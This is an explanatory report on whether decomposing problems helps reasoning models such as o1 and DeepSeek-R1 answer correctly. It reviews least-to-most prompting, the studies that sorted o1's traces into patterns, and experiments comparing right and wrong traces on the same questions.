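# Reasoning patterns in o1-style models: does decomposing a problem and combining the parts make answers more accurate?

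## What a reasoning trace is and what it means to decompose a problem

A reasoning model is a large language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write out extended working before it gives a final answer. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first well-known example, and DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025. Researchers call the working a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Reasoning patterns are moves that recur in these traces, such as restating the question, splitting it into parts, checking a result, or dropping one approach for another.

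People have long been advised to solve a problem by splitting it into parts, solving each part and combining the answers. Reasoning traces contain many examples of this. The pattern may make a model's answers more accurate, but it can also appear in the traces of a model that is accurate for some other reason. Distinguishing these cases requires care with both terms and evidence.

### How a model comes to write a trace

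A language model works on tokens, units of text about the size of a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program then picks one, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as a product over its tokens:

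Pr(x₀, …, xₘ) = ∏ᵢ Pr(xᵢ | x₀, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Each token depends on everything before it, including what the model itself has written. Writing out intermediate results could therefore help, because each result becomes part of the input for the next step, just as the question is.

A trace is text the model generates, like the answer, and is usually enclosed in a pair of tags so that software can separate the two. Xiao and Zhu compare it to the scratch paper a student uses in an exam. In their example, the model is asked for 15% of 80. Between the tags, it splits 15% into 10% and 5%, calculates 8 and 4, and adds them. It gives the answer, 12, after the closing tag.

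Reinforcement learning makes reasoning traces longer and more useful. The model samples several attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, and the program scores each one. DeepSeek used a method called group relative policy optimization, which rates each attempt by how far its score is above or below the group's average. Training then makes the tokens in the better attempts more likely. According to OpenAI's announcement of o1, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the model "learns to break down tricky steps into simpler ones" during this kind of training, but OpenAI has published little about how this happens.

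DeepSeek has published more about its training, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages. A preliminary model, R1-Zero, was trained only by reinforcement learning, with rewards only for correct answers and the right format, and its traces grew longer as training went on. For R1 itself, DeepSeek first trained on example traces, some of which came from R1-Zero and had been corrected by hand, and then ran reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 reasoning examples, trained the base model again on those and 200,000 others, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. So a pattern may appear in R1's traces because it led to right answers or because somebody selected examples that contained it. Marjanović and colleagues make this point about how human-like the traces look, and it applies equally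 to decomposition.

### Which traces outsiders can read

OpenAI chose not to show o1's raw traces, citing user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring an unaltered trace. ChatGPT users saw a model-written summary instead. Researchers who used o1 through its API saw even less. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, had only the final answers and a count of the hidden tokens.

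Companies have since hidden more of the reasoning trace. OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, says that reasoning tokens are hidden, though customers pay for them. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* records that Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full thinking text, while the Claude 4 models returned summaries. Anthropic's *Thinking*, which covers models including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, says that a different model writes the summary, that newer models omit the summary by default, and that no setting returns the raw trace. Google also offers "thought summaries", according to its *Gemini thinking*.

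Full traces come from models whose weights are public, including DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Developers can handle the raw text from gpt-oss themselves, but OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* rules this out for the company's hosted models "for the time being".

A summary of a reasoning trace may leave out false starts and put the remaining steps in a neater order, so counting patterns in summaries partly measures the summariser. We also can't assume that closed models reason like open ones, because open models differ among themselves. Marjanović and colleagues found that Qwen3 reasons much like R1, while gpt-oss shows a very different pattern.

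### One problem, taken apart

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, once included this problem. One hundred real numbers, x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ x₁₀₀, have a sum of 0, and their absolute values have a sum of 1. The largest possible value of x₇₆ − x₁₆ is a fraction m/n in lowest terms. The task is to find m + n.

Below is a short trace composed for illustration, with a label on each move.

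| Text of the trace | Move |
|---|---|
| The numbers are in order, sum to 0, and have absolute values summing to 1. I need the largest x₇₆ − x₁₆. | Restating the problem |
| Say the positive numbers sum to P and the negative ones to −N. Then P − N = 0 and P + N = 1, so P = N = 1/2. | Preparation |
| That leaves two smaller questions. How large can x₇₆ be? How far below zero can x₁₆ go? | Decomposition |
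| Put the whole 1/2 on x₁₀₀. But then x₇₆ is 0. No use, go back. | Backtracking |
| x₇₆ to x₁₀₀ are 25 numbers, none below x₇₆, so 25·x₇₆ ≤ 1/2. If they are all equal, x₇₆ = 1/50. | Sub-reasoning on the first part |
| x₁ to x₁₆ are 16 numbers, none above x₁₆, so 16·x₁₆ ≥ −1/2. If they are all equal, x₁₆ = −1/32. | Sub-reasoning on the second part |
| The difference is 1/50 + 1/32 = 41/800. | Combining |
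| Can both happen at once? Take sixteen numbers at −1/32, fifty-nine at 0, twenty-five at 1/50. The sum is 0, the absolute values sum to 1, the order holds. Yes. | Verification |

The answer after the trace is 41 + 800 = 841.

Strictly, only the third row is decomposition, where one question is split into two. Sub-reasoning is the text that answers one of those two questions. Decompose-and-combine is the whole sequence from the split to the result, 41/800.

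The check at the end catches arithmetic slips and also tests whether the two parts can be combined. A difference can never exceed the largest possible first term minus the smallest possible second term, and it reaches that figure only if a single list of numbers achieves both. Here one does, because the positive numbers sum to 1/2 and the negative numbers sum to −1/2, so making x₇₆ as large as possible doesn't limit how low x₁₆ can go. Without the condition that the numbers sum to 0, x₇₆ could reach 1/25 and x₁₆ could reach −1/16, but not in the same list, because the absolute values of all the numbers must still sum to 1. The same combining step would then give 41/400, which is wrong even though both parts are correct. The true maximum is 1/16, or 25/400, reached when the negative numbers make up the whole of that sum.

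The problem can also be solved another way. *A Comparative Study on Reasoning Patterns of OpenAI's o1 Model* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) includes the summary of o1's thinking on this question, which o1 answered correctly. The summary contains the equation b = (16/25)a, which follows if sixteen numbers equal −a, twenty-five equal b, and the total is 0. Combining this with the condition on absolute values gives 32a = 1 and the same two fractions as above. So o1 seems to have solved for both unknowns together instead of treating them as separate problems, which counts as decomposition only under a loose definition of the term.

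### Decomposition before reasoning models

The idea is older than o1. In 2022 the usual way to get working out of a model was chain-of-thought prompting: the user showed it worked examples, or simply asked it to think step by step. This did poorly on problems harder than the examples. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, proposed a remedy in two stages. One prompt asks the model to list the subproblems, and further prompts have it solve them in order, each with the earlier answers in view. In the notation of Xiao and Zhu, slightly simplified, with p₀ for the original problem:

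{p₁, …, pₙ} = G(p₀)

aᵢ = S(pᵢ, given p₀ and all earlier subproblems and answers)

Step G generates subproblems, and step S solves them one at a time. A final call to S uses all the partial answers to produce the answer to the original problem, p₀.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on code-davinci-002, a model in the GPT-3 family. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of a list of words. In another, SCAN, it had to turn commands such as "look thrice after jump" into sequences of actions, with test sequences longer than the training ones. They also used GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems.

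| Task | Chain-of-thought, % correct | Least-to-most, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Last letters, 12 words | 31.8 | 74.0 |
| SCAN, longer sequences | 16.2 | 99.7 |
| GSM8K, all problems | 60.87 | 62.39 |
| GSM8K, two steps | 76.68 | 74.53 |
| GSM8K, five or more steps | 39.07 | 45.23 |

Splitting a problem improves accuracy greatly when the split is mechanical, but only slightly otherwise. On two-step arithmetic, splitting did slightly worse. Almost all the GSM8K problems the method failed became solvable once a person supplied the split, which suggests that the main difficulty was finding the right parts. On the other two tasks, many of the remaining errors occurred when the model combined the parts. It dropped or doubled a letter, or it read "after" as "and" and put two correct action sequences in the wrong order. The prompts also transferred poorly to other kinds of problems. For example,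 one that showed how to split arithmetic problems did not help with a question like "Did Aristotle use a laptop?"

Self-ask, a method from Press and colleagues, has the model write and answer follow-up questions before it answers the original question. According to Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Scaling of LLMs*, the method was meant to narrow the "compositionality gap", which is the share of questions a model gets wrong among those whose parts it can all answer correctly. For example, a model may correctly answer that Einstein was born in Germany and that Berlin is the capital of Germany, but still fail when asked for the capital of the country where Einstein was born. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) lists other methods of the time, including decomposed prompting, which sends each subproblem to a specialised prompt, and successive prompting, which chooses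 each new subproblem only after the model has answered the previous one.

All of these methods impose the split from outside, so it is clear where the problem is divided. Yang and colleagues call this explicit decomposition and contrast it with implicit decomposition, in which the model writes steps without first naming the subproblems. Traces from reasoning models mix both kinds, so anyone analyzing a trace has to find them in the text.

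### How researchers label traces

Researchers do this with a taxonomy, a fixed list of patterns with definitions. Many taxonomies begin with people reading traces. Marjanović and colleagues read R1's traces by hand, after noticing that its line breaks do not reliably separate units of thought, and settled on four stages. The model first defines the problem. In a "bloom cycle", it then splits the problem and reaches a first answer. It reconsiders in any number of "reconstruction cycles" and then makes a final decision. In one of their examples, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white. R1 splits the question by colour, gets 3, and then repeatedly reconsiders what "half that much" refers to. They call such repetition rumination.

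Reading thousands of traces takes too long, so researchers often give the definitions to another language model and have it label the traces. Marjanović and colleagues gave GPT-4o their rules and some human-labelled examples, had it label 400 traces, 100 from each of four kinds of task, and inspected the output. A third approach doesn't define the patterns in advance. A program turns each stretch of text into a vector of numbers and groups the vectors that lie close together, and people then name the groups. This can reveal patterns nobody thought to look for, but the groups may reflect wording or subject matter as much as reasoning.

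Any such labels need a test of whether a second labeller would assign the same ones. Raw percentage agreement flatters the labels when a pattern is rare. Suppose two people each mark 10 of 100 steps as decomposition and agree on 90 of the 100. That sounds good, but people who marked 10 steps each at random would agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

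Kappa here is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The labellers agree on only 5 of the 15 steps that either of them marked. A high kappa means the definitions are clear enough for others to apply. It cannot show that the model's internal computation has the structure the labels describe, because both labellers see only the text.

### Three grades of evidence

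If the labels are reliable, they at least show how often a pattern occurs. The first sorting of o1's traces, into six patterns, rests mainly on such counts. Frequency alone is weak evidence that a pattern helps, because a pattern that occurs in nearly every trace also occurs in the wrong ones. In one trace, for example, R1 works out how many ways eight people can sit at a round table if three of them must sit together. It first treats the three as a block and gets 720, which is correct. It then fixes one of the three, Pierre, in place, seats the other two on either side of him, and gets 240, because it misses the arrangements in which Pierre sits at the end of the trio. Later it gets 480. A frequency count would record decomposition for the correct answer and for both wrong ones.

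Stronger evidence comes from association, where a pattern appears more often in traces that end in correct answers. The main confounder is problem difficulty. Marjanović and colleagues found that R1 repeats itself more on harder mathematics problems, which models also get wrong more often, so repetition would be associated with wrong answers even if it did no harm. Comparing right and wrong traces on the same question removes much of this confounding, but an early mistake could still cause both the unusual pattern and the wrong answer.

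Only an intervention, which changes the pattern and measures what happens to accuracy, gives direct evidence of cause. Least-to-most prompting was an early example. For GSM8K, Zhou and colleagues made the comparison prompt by deleting the decomposition from an otherwise identical example, so the difference of about 1.5 percentage points is a fair estimate of what the split added there. But interventions seldom change only one thing. A prompt that demonstrates splitting is also longer, so on the last-letter task Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of length by giving chain-of-thought prompting more examples. With eight examples it reached 38.4% on twelve-word lists, still far below the 74.0% for least-to-most prompting, so extra length explains little of that gain.

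## The 2024 study that sorted o1's reasoning into six patterns

Least-to-most prompting tells a model to split a problem into parts. Nobody outside OpenAI had told o1 to do this, so when it appeared in September 2024, researchers began by describing what it did. A month later, Wu and colleagues published one such description, which compared o1's scores with those of an ordinary model, GPT-4o, and of several methods that make GPT-4o work longer on each problem. They also sorted samples of o1's reasoning into six patterns and suggested that two of them, divide and conquer and self-refinement, "might be the key to o1's success".

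The results come from o1-preview and o1-mini, two early versions of o1 that OpenAI has since retired from its API, so outsiders can no longer repeat the work on them.

### Four benchmarks, with the easy questions removed

HotpotQA questions require facts from several documents. Collie's tasks involve writing text that obeys constraints, such as a paragraph of exactly three sentences without the word "of". The programming problems came from the bronze level of the USACO contest. The math problems came from three years of AIME exams and included the problem about a hundred real numbers worked through earlier.

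To get questions that would separate the models, Wu and colleagues gave the HotpotQA and Collie items to models from the Llama, Qwen, Yi and Claude families and threw out any item that more than two of them got right. They picked harder USACO problems in a similar way and left AIME unfiltered. This left 274 HotpotQA questions, 226 Collie tasks, 139 USACO problems and 90 AIME problems. Scores on the filtered sets are low partly because the filtering removed easier items.

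They ran four methods on GPT-4o:

- Best-of-N: GPT-4o writes N answers, and a judge, also GPT-4o, picks one.
- Step-wise best-of-N: GPT-4o breaks the problem into subproblems. At each step it writes N candidate responses, given the earlier subproblems and answers, and the judge picks one. This continues until it reaches an answer to the original problem.
- Self-Refine: GPT-4o criticises its own answer and revises it, several times over.
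- Agent workflow: GPT-4o splits the task, plans the parts and can use tools, under instructions written for that kind of task. For USACO and AIME, Wu and colleagues used two ready-made assistants from OpenAI's GPTs, code copilot and math solver.

| Model or method | HotpotQA | Collie | USACO | AIME | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 14.59 | 34.07 | 44.60 | 44.00 | 34.32 |
| o1-mini | 15.32 | 53.53 | 12.23 | 62.00 | 35.77 |
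| GPT-4o alone | 13.14 | 43.36 | 5.04 | 12.22 | 18.44 |
| Best-of-N, N = 4 | 13.50 | 39.82 | 5.04 | 12.22 | 17.65 |
| Best-of-N, N = 8 | 16.42 | 38.50 | 7.91 | 13.33 | 19.04 |
| Step-wise best-of-N, N = 1 | 13.50 | 5.31 | 0.00 | 5.56 | 6.09 |
| Step-wise best-of-N, N = 4 | 15.69 | 19.55 | 0.00 | 7.78 | 9.79 |
| Self-Refine | 13.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 9.23 | 5.62 |
| Agent workflow | 14.96 | 46.07 | 22.22 | 15.56 | 24.70 |

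All figures are percentages correct, and the overall score is the plain average of the four benchmarks. The overall step-wise score at N = 4 is printed as 9.79, but the four printed scores average 10.76. A Collie score of 15.69 would give exactly 9.79, and 15.69 is also the HotpotQA score next to it, which suggests a copying error. Elsewhere, Wu and colleagues put the same Collie score below 12%. The agent workflow's 22.22% on USACO is also odd, because no whole number of problems out of 139 gives that percentage. These discrepancies don't change the broad picture, but small differences between rows deserve little weight.

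o1's advantage was far from uniform. It was large in mathematics and, for o1-preview, in programming. On HotpotQA every method landed between 36 and 45 correct answers out of 274, and o1-preview got 40. On Collie, o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o, with 77 correct against 98.

### Splitting problems made GPT-4o worse

Step-wise best-of-N is close to decompose-and-combine imposed from outside, and it roughly halved GPT-4o's overall score. The comparison is cleaner with N = 1, where the judge has only one candidate at each step and the main change is the splitting itself. In that version, the overall score fell to a third of GPT-4o's score alone. GPT-4o solved 12 Collie tasks instead of 98, 5 AIME problems instead of 11, and no USACO problems instead of 7. Writing four candidates per step recovered part of the loss.

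Splitting may have helped a little on HotpotQA, the apparent exception, but the extra sampling could account for most of the gain. The step-wise method with N = 4 raised GPT-4o's score by 2.55 percentage points, or seven questions. With N = 1, splitting gained only one question, and best-of-N with eight complete answers and no splitting did better than either.

Wu and colleagues argue that the method did badly because its many intermediate steps made the working so long that GPT-4o lost track of the original question. Their token counts only partly support this. The intermediate steps averaged about 450 tokens on Collie and 440 on USACO, where the method did badly, but 274 on HotpotQA and 263 on AIME, the lowest average. On AIME, splitting the problems still reduced GPT-4o's correct answers by more than a third.

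How easily a problem can be divided into parts probably matters more. A HotpotQA question can often be split into lookups, with each one supplying a single name for the next. The rules of a Collie task apply to the whole paragraph, so a sentence that is fine alone can still break them. Wu and colleagues also point out that errors build up because each step relies on the ones before it.

Some of the damage may come from formatting rather than reasoning. A correct paragraph fails the Collie check if the model adds commentary around it, and Wu and colleagues suspect that Self-Refine scored zero there because the revised answers drifted from the required format. A later result makes this more plausible. In *ZebraLogic*, Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to find and correct mistakes in its solutions to logic puzzles, and reminded it to keep the original answer format. Accuracy barely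 changed, rising from 31.7% to 33.0% after one round and falling to 32.1% after a second.

The agent workflow also splits tasks, and it raised GPT-4o's overall score to 24.70. About two thirds of that gain came from USACO. Wu and colleagues credit the task-specific instructions, which they think cut out unnecessary reasoning. They did not test those instructions without the splitting, or the splitting without the tools, so it is unclear which part caused the gain. Still, one method that splits tasks raised GPT-4o's score and another lowered it, which counts against any claim that splitting a problem helps by itself.

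### What the six patterns are

The six patterns came from comparing o1's reasoning across the four benchmarks.

| Pattern | What o1 does |
|---|---|
| Systematic analysis | Looks at the overall structure of the problem, its inputs, outputs and constraints, then chooses an algorithm and data structures |
| Method reuse | Recognises a classic problem, such as finding the shortest path through a network, and applies the known method |
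| Divide and conquer | Breaks the problem into subproblems and builds the overall solution by solving them |
| Self-refinement | Assesses its reasoning along the way and corrects errors |
| Context identification | Summarises the parts of the supplied material that bear on the question, then answers |
| Emphasising constraints | Keeps restating the rules that the text it writes must obey |

Divide and conquer here means the whole decompose-and-combine sequence. Self-refinement covers both verification and the repair that follows it.

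In their definitions, Wu and colleagues describe context identification as something o1 does on datasets like HotpotQA, and emphasising constraints as something it does on datasets like Collie. Their finding that o1 tends to use these two patterns on HotpotQA and Collie therefore more or less follows from the definitions. The categories also overlap. In the published USACO example, about the order in which a farmer milks cows, o1 starts by analysing the given constraints and how they shape the order. A labeller could reasonably call that systematic analysis or emphasising constraints.

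The HotpotQA example is a simple case of divide and conquer. o1 has to name a film by tracing a series of Universal Studios attractions. An attraction based on *The Tonight Show* replaced a second attraction, which had replaced a third based on the film. o1 works out that *Race Through New York* replaced *Twister*, and that *Twister* had replaced *Ghostbusters Spooktacular*. Each replacement is one subproblem, and combining the two results gives the answer.

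But Wu and colleagues print the summary from the ChatGPT interface, not o1's trace. Between the two useful passages, under the heading "Trying another way", the summary turns to Disney's plans for a *Guardians of the Galaxy* ride at a different park. This could be a real detour in o1's reasoning or a quirk of the summariser. The summary of the Collie example contains a promise to avoid mentioning "policies or hidden reasoning", which has no bearing on a paragraph about a sunrise and may well come from the summariser's instructions.

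### The case for "the key to o1's success"

The claim about divide and conquer and self-refinement rests on how often the patterns occurred, which Wu and colleagues counted in only 20 to 30 samples from each benchmark. If a pattern appeared in 15 of 25 samples, for example, its true share could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 77%. They also report no test of whether a second labeller would have assigned the same patterns.

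They also give different answers about which patterns were most frequent. In the introduction, they name divide and conquer and self-refinement. In the results, they name systematic analysis and divide and conquer, but conclude in the same sentence that self-refinement and divide and conquer together play a crucial role. For mathematics and code, they name method reuse and divide and conquer. Divide and conquer is on every list, so it was probably common, but there is less evidence that self-refinement was.

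Even with perfect counts, it would be unclear whether o1 divided problems more often than GPT-4o, which it beat, because Wu and colleagues did not count the patterns in GPT-4o's answers. They also compared o1's right and wrong answers only by length, not by pattern, and on any one benchmark o1 used about as many reasoning tokens when wrong as when right. By contrast, Lin and colleagues found that on logic puzzles, o1-preview usually wrote more before a wrong answer. Their puzzles vary widely in size, though, so it may have written more simply because the puzzles it got wrong were harder.

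According to Wu and colleagues, o1 used divide and conquer on all four benchmarks, but o1-preview had little or no advantage over GPT-4o on two of them. The use of this pattern therefore doesn't explain why o1-preview had an advantage only on the other two. Step-wise best-of-N and Self-Refine, the nearest prompted equivalents of the two favoured patterns, also lowered GPT-4o's overall score the most.

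However, o1 learned its reasoning patterns in training, and may be much better than a prompted GPT-4o at choosing where to split a problem and what to check. This is plausible, but it would attribute o1's advantage to its training rather than to the pattern itself. A comparison by the research organisation Epoch AI gives some support to this explanation. As The Decoder reported, Epoch estimated that even $1,000 of extra output from GPT-4o would leave it more than 10 percentage points below o1-preview. Epoch's researchers thought better reinforcement learning and search were the likely reasons, and said better training data could also have contributed.

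A reasoning pattern can leave much of a model's accuracy unexplained, as an experiment with ciphers shows. McCoy and colleagues asked o1-preview to decode messages in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Whatever the message, the problem can be split into one small subproblem per letter. Yet accuracy ranged from 47% when the decoded text was an improbable string of words to 92% when it was a probable one. Whether or not o1-preview worked letter by letter, it was not reliable on a problem that can be split perfectly.

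### Counting words in OpenAI's own examples

OpenAI released eight full traces in its launch post, each for a different kind of task, and other researchers worked from these. In *O1 Replication Journey*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) counted the words and phrases that appeared most often in each trace.

| Trace | Tokens | "Wait" | "Alternatively" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher | 8,915 | 13 | 21 |
| Mathematics | 18,751 | 14 | 7 |

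They read "wait" and "alternatively" as signs of reflection and self-correction, and argued that words that signal branching become more frequent as problems get harder. Raw counts are a poor test of this because longer traces contain more of almost every word. The mathematics trace is twice as long as the cipher trace, but "wait" appears in it about 0.7 times per thousand tokens, compared with about 1.5 in the cipher trace. There is only one trace per kind of task, so either figure could be due to the particular problem.

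Keywords are better suited to finding backtracking than decomposition, because writers often say when they change course, but no word reliably marks where they split a question into parts. Qin and colleagues therefore also had two doctoral students in mathematics read o1's work on a polynomial equation and outline its structure. They concluded that o1 breaks complex equations into simpler components, rechecks its results and tests hypotheses. They also offered a hypothesis about why such reasoning works, but said they lacked the evidence to confirm it.

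They did run one experiment that changed a reasoning pattern. They took a small mathematics model and trained it further on one of two versions of 327 solutions. The first version contained only correct steps. The second also included wrong turns, after which the solution recognized the error and returned to the correct path. They called training on the second version journey learning. On 500 test problems, the model trained with wrong turns got 47.0% right, compared with 38.6% for the model trained without them. With a different starting model, the scores were 42.8% and 34.8%.

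Both versions of a solution came from the same tree of reasoning steps, so both contained a correct path through the problem. The gain of about eight points is therefore evidence that backtracking and correction help, but it is little evidence about decomposition. Even the evidence for backtracking is imperfect, because the versions with wrong turns were longer and GPT-4o had rewritten them to read more smoothly.

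One of the answers that Qin and colleagues published from their trained model shows how such words can mislead. The task is to find two unknown coefficients, *a* and *b*, in a product of polynomials. The model makes an arithmetic error and gets *a* = −3.5 instead of −3. It then tests this value against another equation, writes −16 = −10 − 7, and states that this "checks", although the right-hand side is −17. The next test exposes the error, and the model writes "Wait a second" and corrects it. A program that looks for words of checking would count two verifications here, although only the second test worked.

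### A second list of six

In December 2024, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues published *Scaling of Search and Learning*, a roadmap for building a model like o1. They argued that a model needs certain human-like behaviours before reinforcement learning begins so that it can explore different solutions, and they found six of them in o1. Their list covers the same behaviours as the earlier one but groups them differently.

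| What happens in the text | Wu and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Working out what the problem asks | Systematic analysis | Problem analysis |
| Splitting it | Divide and conquer | Task decomposition |
| Solving the parts | Divide and conquer | Task completion |
| Joining the results | Divide and conquer | No separate label |
| Checking | Self-refinement | Self-evaluation |
| Repairing an error | Self-refinement | Self-correction |
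| Proposing another approach | No separate label | Alternative proposal |
| Applying a known method | Method reuse | No separate label |

The difference can affect how often decomposition is counted. If a model splits a problem into three parts and gets stuck on the second, that is clearly task decomposition under the roadmap's definition. It is much less clear whether it is also divide and conquer, which includes building the overall solution. Neither list has a separate label for joining the parts, although least-to-most prompting often failed at that step on some tasks.

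Zeng and colleagues illustrate each behaviour with a line or two and give no counts. Their example of task decomposition comes from a programming problem, where o1 lists steps such as taking in the text, removing any spaces and interpreting the text. The example shows that o1 could write a plan for a short program, but not that writing the plan made the program correct.

All six examples come from OpenAI's launch post, which Qin and colleagues also used. The two teams' findings that o1 breaks problems down and corrects itself are therefore not independent, and OpenAI had already said in the post that o1 learns to do both. The traces are useful because they are o1's own text rather than a summary, but OpenAI chose them to illustrate what it called a leap forward, and they give little idea of what o1 wrote when it failed.

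### Gaps in the steps that o1 did show

Users could read the summary and any working o1 included in its final answer. Lin and colleagues examined this working on 1,000 logic grid puzzles, in which clues determine, for example, who lives in which house and what each person drinks. A puzzle with N houses and M attributes has (N!)ᴹ possible arrangements, which is 216 for three houses and three attributes and about 25 billion for five of each.

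o1-preview solved 71.4% of the puzzles and GPT-4o solved 31.7%. On the largest puzzles, with at least ten billion arrangements, the figures were 17.0% and 0.5%. The final version of o1, which came later, reached 81.0% overall and 42.5% on the largest.

Each model was prompted to include its reasoning with its solution. The visible reasoning averaged 402 tokens for o1-preview and 544 for GPT-4o, but o1-preview also produced a hidden trace that averaged 5,346 tokens. A reader of the answers therefore saw about 7% of what o1-preview wrote.

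Lin and colleagues read a selection of these answers. On small and medium puzzles, o1-preview's visible steps tended to be complete, though o1-mini sometimes skipped ahead to the solution. On larger puzzles, the steps were often very incomplete and sometimes wrong, especially where the solution required backtracking. In one example, o1 rules out Houses 1, 4 and 5 for a resident called Bob and concludes that he lives in House 3. It never rules out House 2, but its final solution is correct.

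The argument in that step fails, so it can't be what established the answer. A labeller would probably still mark the step as finished sub-reasoning, because it addresses one small question, excludes some possibilities and draws a conclusion. o1 may have ruled out House 2 in its hidden trace and omitted that from the written solution, or it may have guessed. Lin and colleagues lean towards describing some of this reasoning as guessing, and they saw similar gaps in GPT-4o's answers.

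The ChatGPT summaries helped Lin and colleagues only a little. The summaries sometimes gave intermediate results, but not the reasons for them. They did show o1 noticing contradictions and going back to the clues, under headings such as "Reevaluating assumptions". Lin and colleagues hardly ever saw GPT-4o do this, and they suggested that the habit may be a key factor in o1's success on complex problems.

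## Right and wrong traces compared on the same question

Lin and colleagues suggested that o1 did well on complex puzzles partly because it revisited its assumptions. If so, traces with more checking and backtracking should end in right answers more often. Pooling all of a model's traces is a poor test of this, because hard questions produce both longer traces and more wrong answers.

Suppose a model attempts an easy question and a hard one 16 times each, with these invented results.

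| Question | Right answers | Average length when right | Wrong answers | Average length when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14 | 3,000 characters | 2 | 2,000 characters |
| Hard | 4 | 21,000 characters | 12 | 20,000 characters |
| Pooled | 18 | 7,000 characters | 14 | 17,429 characters |

On each question, the right traces are 1,000 characters longer than the wrong ones, but in the pooled figures the wrong traces are about two and a half times as long as the right ones.

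Real data have the same problem. *Too long; didn't solve* (2026) reports that models generally fail more often on mathematics problems with longer statements and reference solutions. Reasoning patterns also vary with difficulty. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), proposing hypotheses takes up more of the trace as problems get harder.

### Sixteen attempts at each question

In September 2025, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, dealt with this by comparing attempts at the same question. They used ten models whose reasoning they could read, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3 mini, DeepSeek-R1, and models from the Qwen3 and gpt-oss families. Each model attempted every question 16 times. The questions were 300 problems from HARP, a set drawn from US mathematics competitions, and the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond.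 They measured three things in each trace:

- Length is the number of characters.
- Review ratio is the share of those characters in passages that check, restate, delete or go back over earlier material. A program cut the trace at phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and a language model labelled each piece as progress or review.
- Failed-step fraction is the share of reasoning steps that the model tried and abandoned.

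To get the third measure, they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet redraw each trace as a graph. Each step is a node, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the second uses information from the first. Claude also marked the failed attempts. Then:

failed-step fraction = failed nodes / all nodes

The AIME trace composed earlier, about a hundred ordered numbers, might give this graph.

| Node | Step | Draws on | Status |
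|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Problem statement | – | Kept |
| 2 | The positive numbers sum to 1/2, the negative ones to −1/2 | 1 | Kept |
| 3 | Split: how large can x₇₆ be, and how low can x₁₆ go? | 2 | Kept |
| 4 | Put the whole 1/2 on x₁₀₀ | 3 | Failed |
| 5 | x₇₆ = 1/50 | 3 | Kept |
| 6 | x₁₆ = −1/32 | 3 | Kept |
| 7 | The difference is 41/800 | 5 and 6 | Kept |
| 8 | Check that both values fit one list | 7 | Kept |
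| 9 | Final answer, 841 | 8 | Kept |

One of the nine nodes failed, so the failed fraction is about 0.11. An attempt with three more dead ends would score 4/12, or 0.33, even if it reached the same answer. A node counts as failed only if the model gave up on that step. A step with an unnoticed arithmetic error counts as successful, so a trace with a wrong answer can score zero.

To remove the effect of difficulty, Feng and colleagues subtracted the question's average from each trace's value. They did the same with correctness, scored as 1 or 0, and then correlated the two sets of differences separately for each model. In the invented example, average length is 2,875 characters on the easy question and 20,250 on the hard one. Right traces are 125 and 750 characters above those averages, and wrong traces are 875 and 250 below them, so greater length now correlates with correctness. Questions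 that a model always or never got right drop out, because they don't have both right and wrong traces to compare.

As a second check, they fitted a regression in which each question has its own baseline:

logit P(trace i is right) = β₀ + β₁mᵢ + u(question of i)

Here m is the measure, and u accounts for some questions being harder than others. Wherever the correlation was statistically significant, β₁ was also significant and had the same sign.

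### Shorter traces, less review and fewer dead ends

For most models, shorter traces and traces with less review were more often right, in both mathematics and science. In mathematics, though, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces were more often right when they contained more review. The failed-step fraction gave the most consistent result, since traces with a lower fraction were more often right in all ten models and on both sets of questions.

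These links were clearest on the three hardest levels of HARP. On easier problems the results were mixed, and some DeepSeek models did better with longer traces or more review. The timing of the first dead end made little difference.

An early mistake, such as misreading the question, could still have caused both the dead ends and the wrong answer. For every model except Claude, the 16 attempts also came from four temperature settings, which control how randomly the model picks each token. More randomness could produce both more false starts and more errors.

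The result also depends on whether researchers count hedging words or self-corrections. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) uses regressions that control for the question, the model and the length of the trace. On one of two tasks, wrong traces had about 0.4 more hedging words per thousand characters than right ones. Self-correction showed no clear difference on either task.

### Choosing a trace and deleting its dead ends

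Feng and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether dead ends cause wrong answers. In the first, they had each model produce 64 traces per problem and compared ways of picking one. Picking the trace with the lowest failed-step fraction beat picking at random for every model, and it generally beat picking by length or review. The gain on AIME 2025 was roughly 5 to 13 percentage points according to the results section, but up to 10 according to the introduction. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so 10 points is three problems.

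They call this causal evidence, but the experiment changes only which finished trace counts as the model's answer, not how many dead ends any trace has. The gain shows that the fraction is useful for telling right attempts from wrong ones on new problems, which is still an association.

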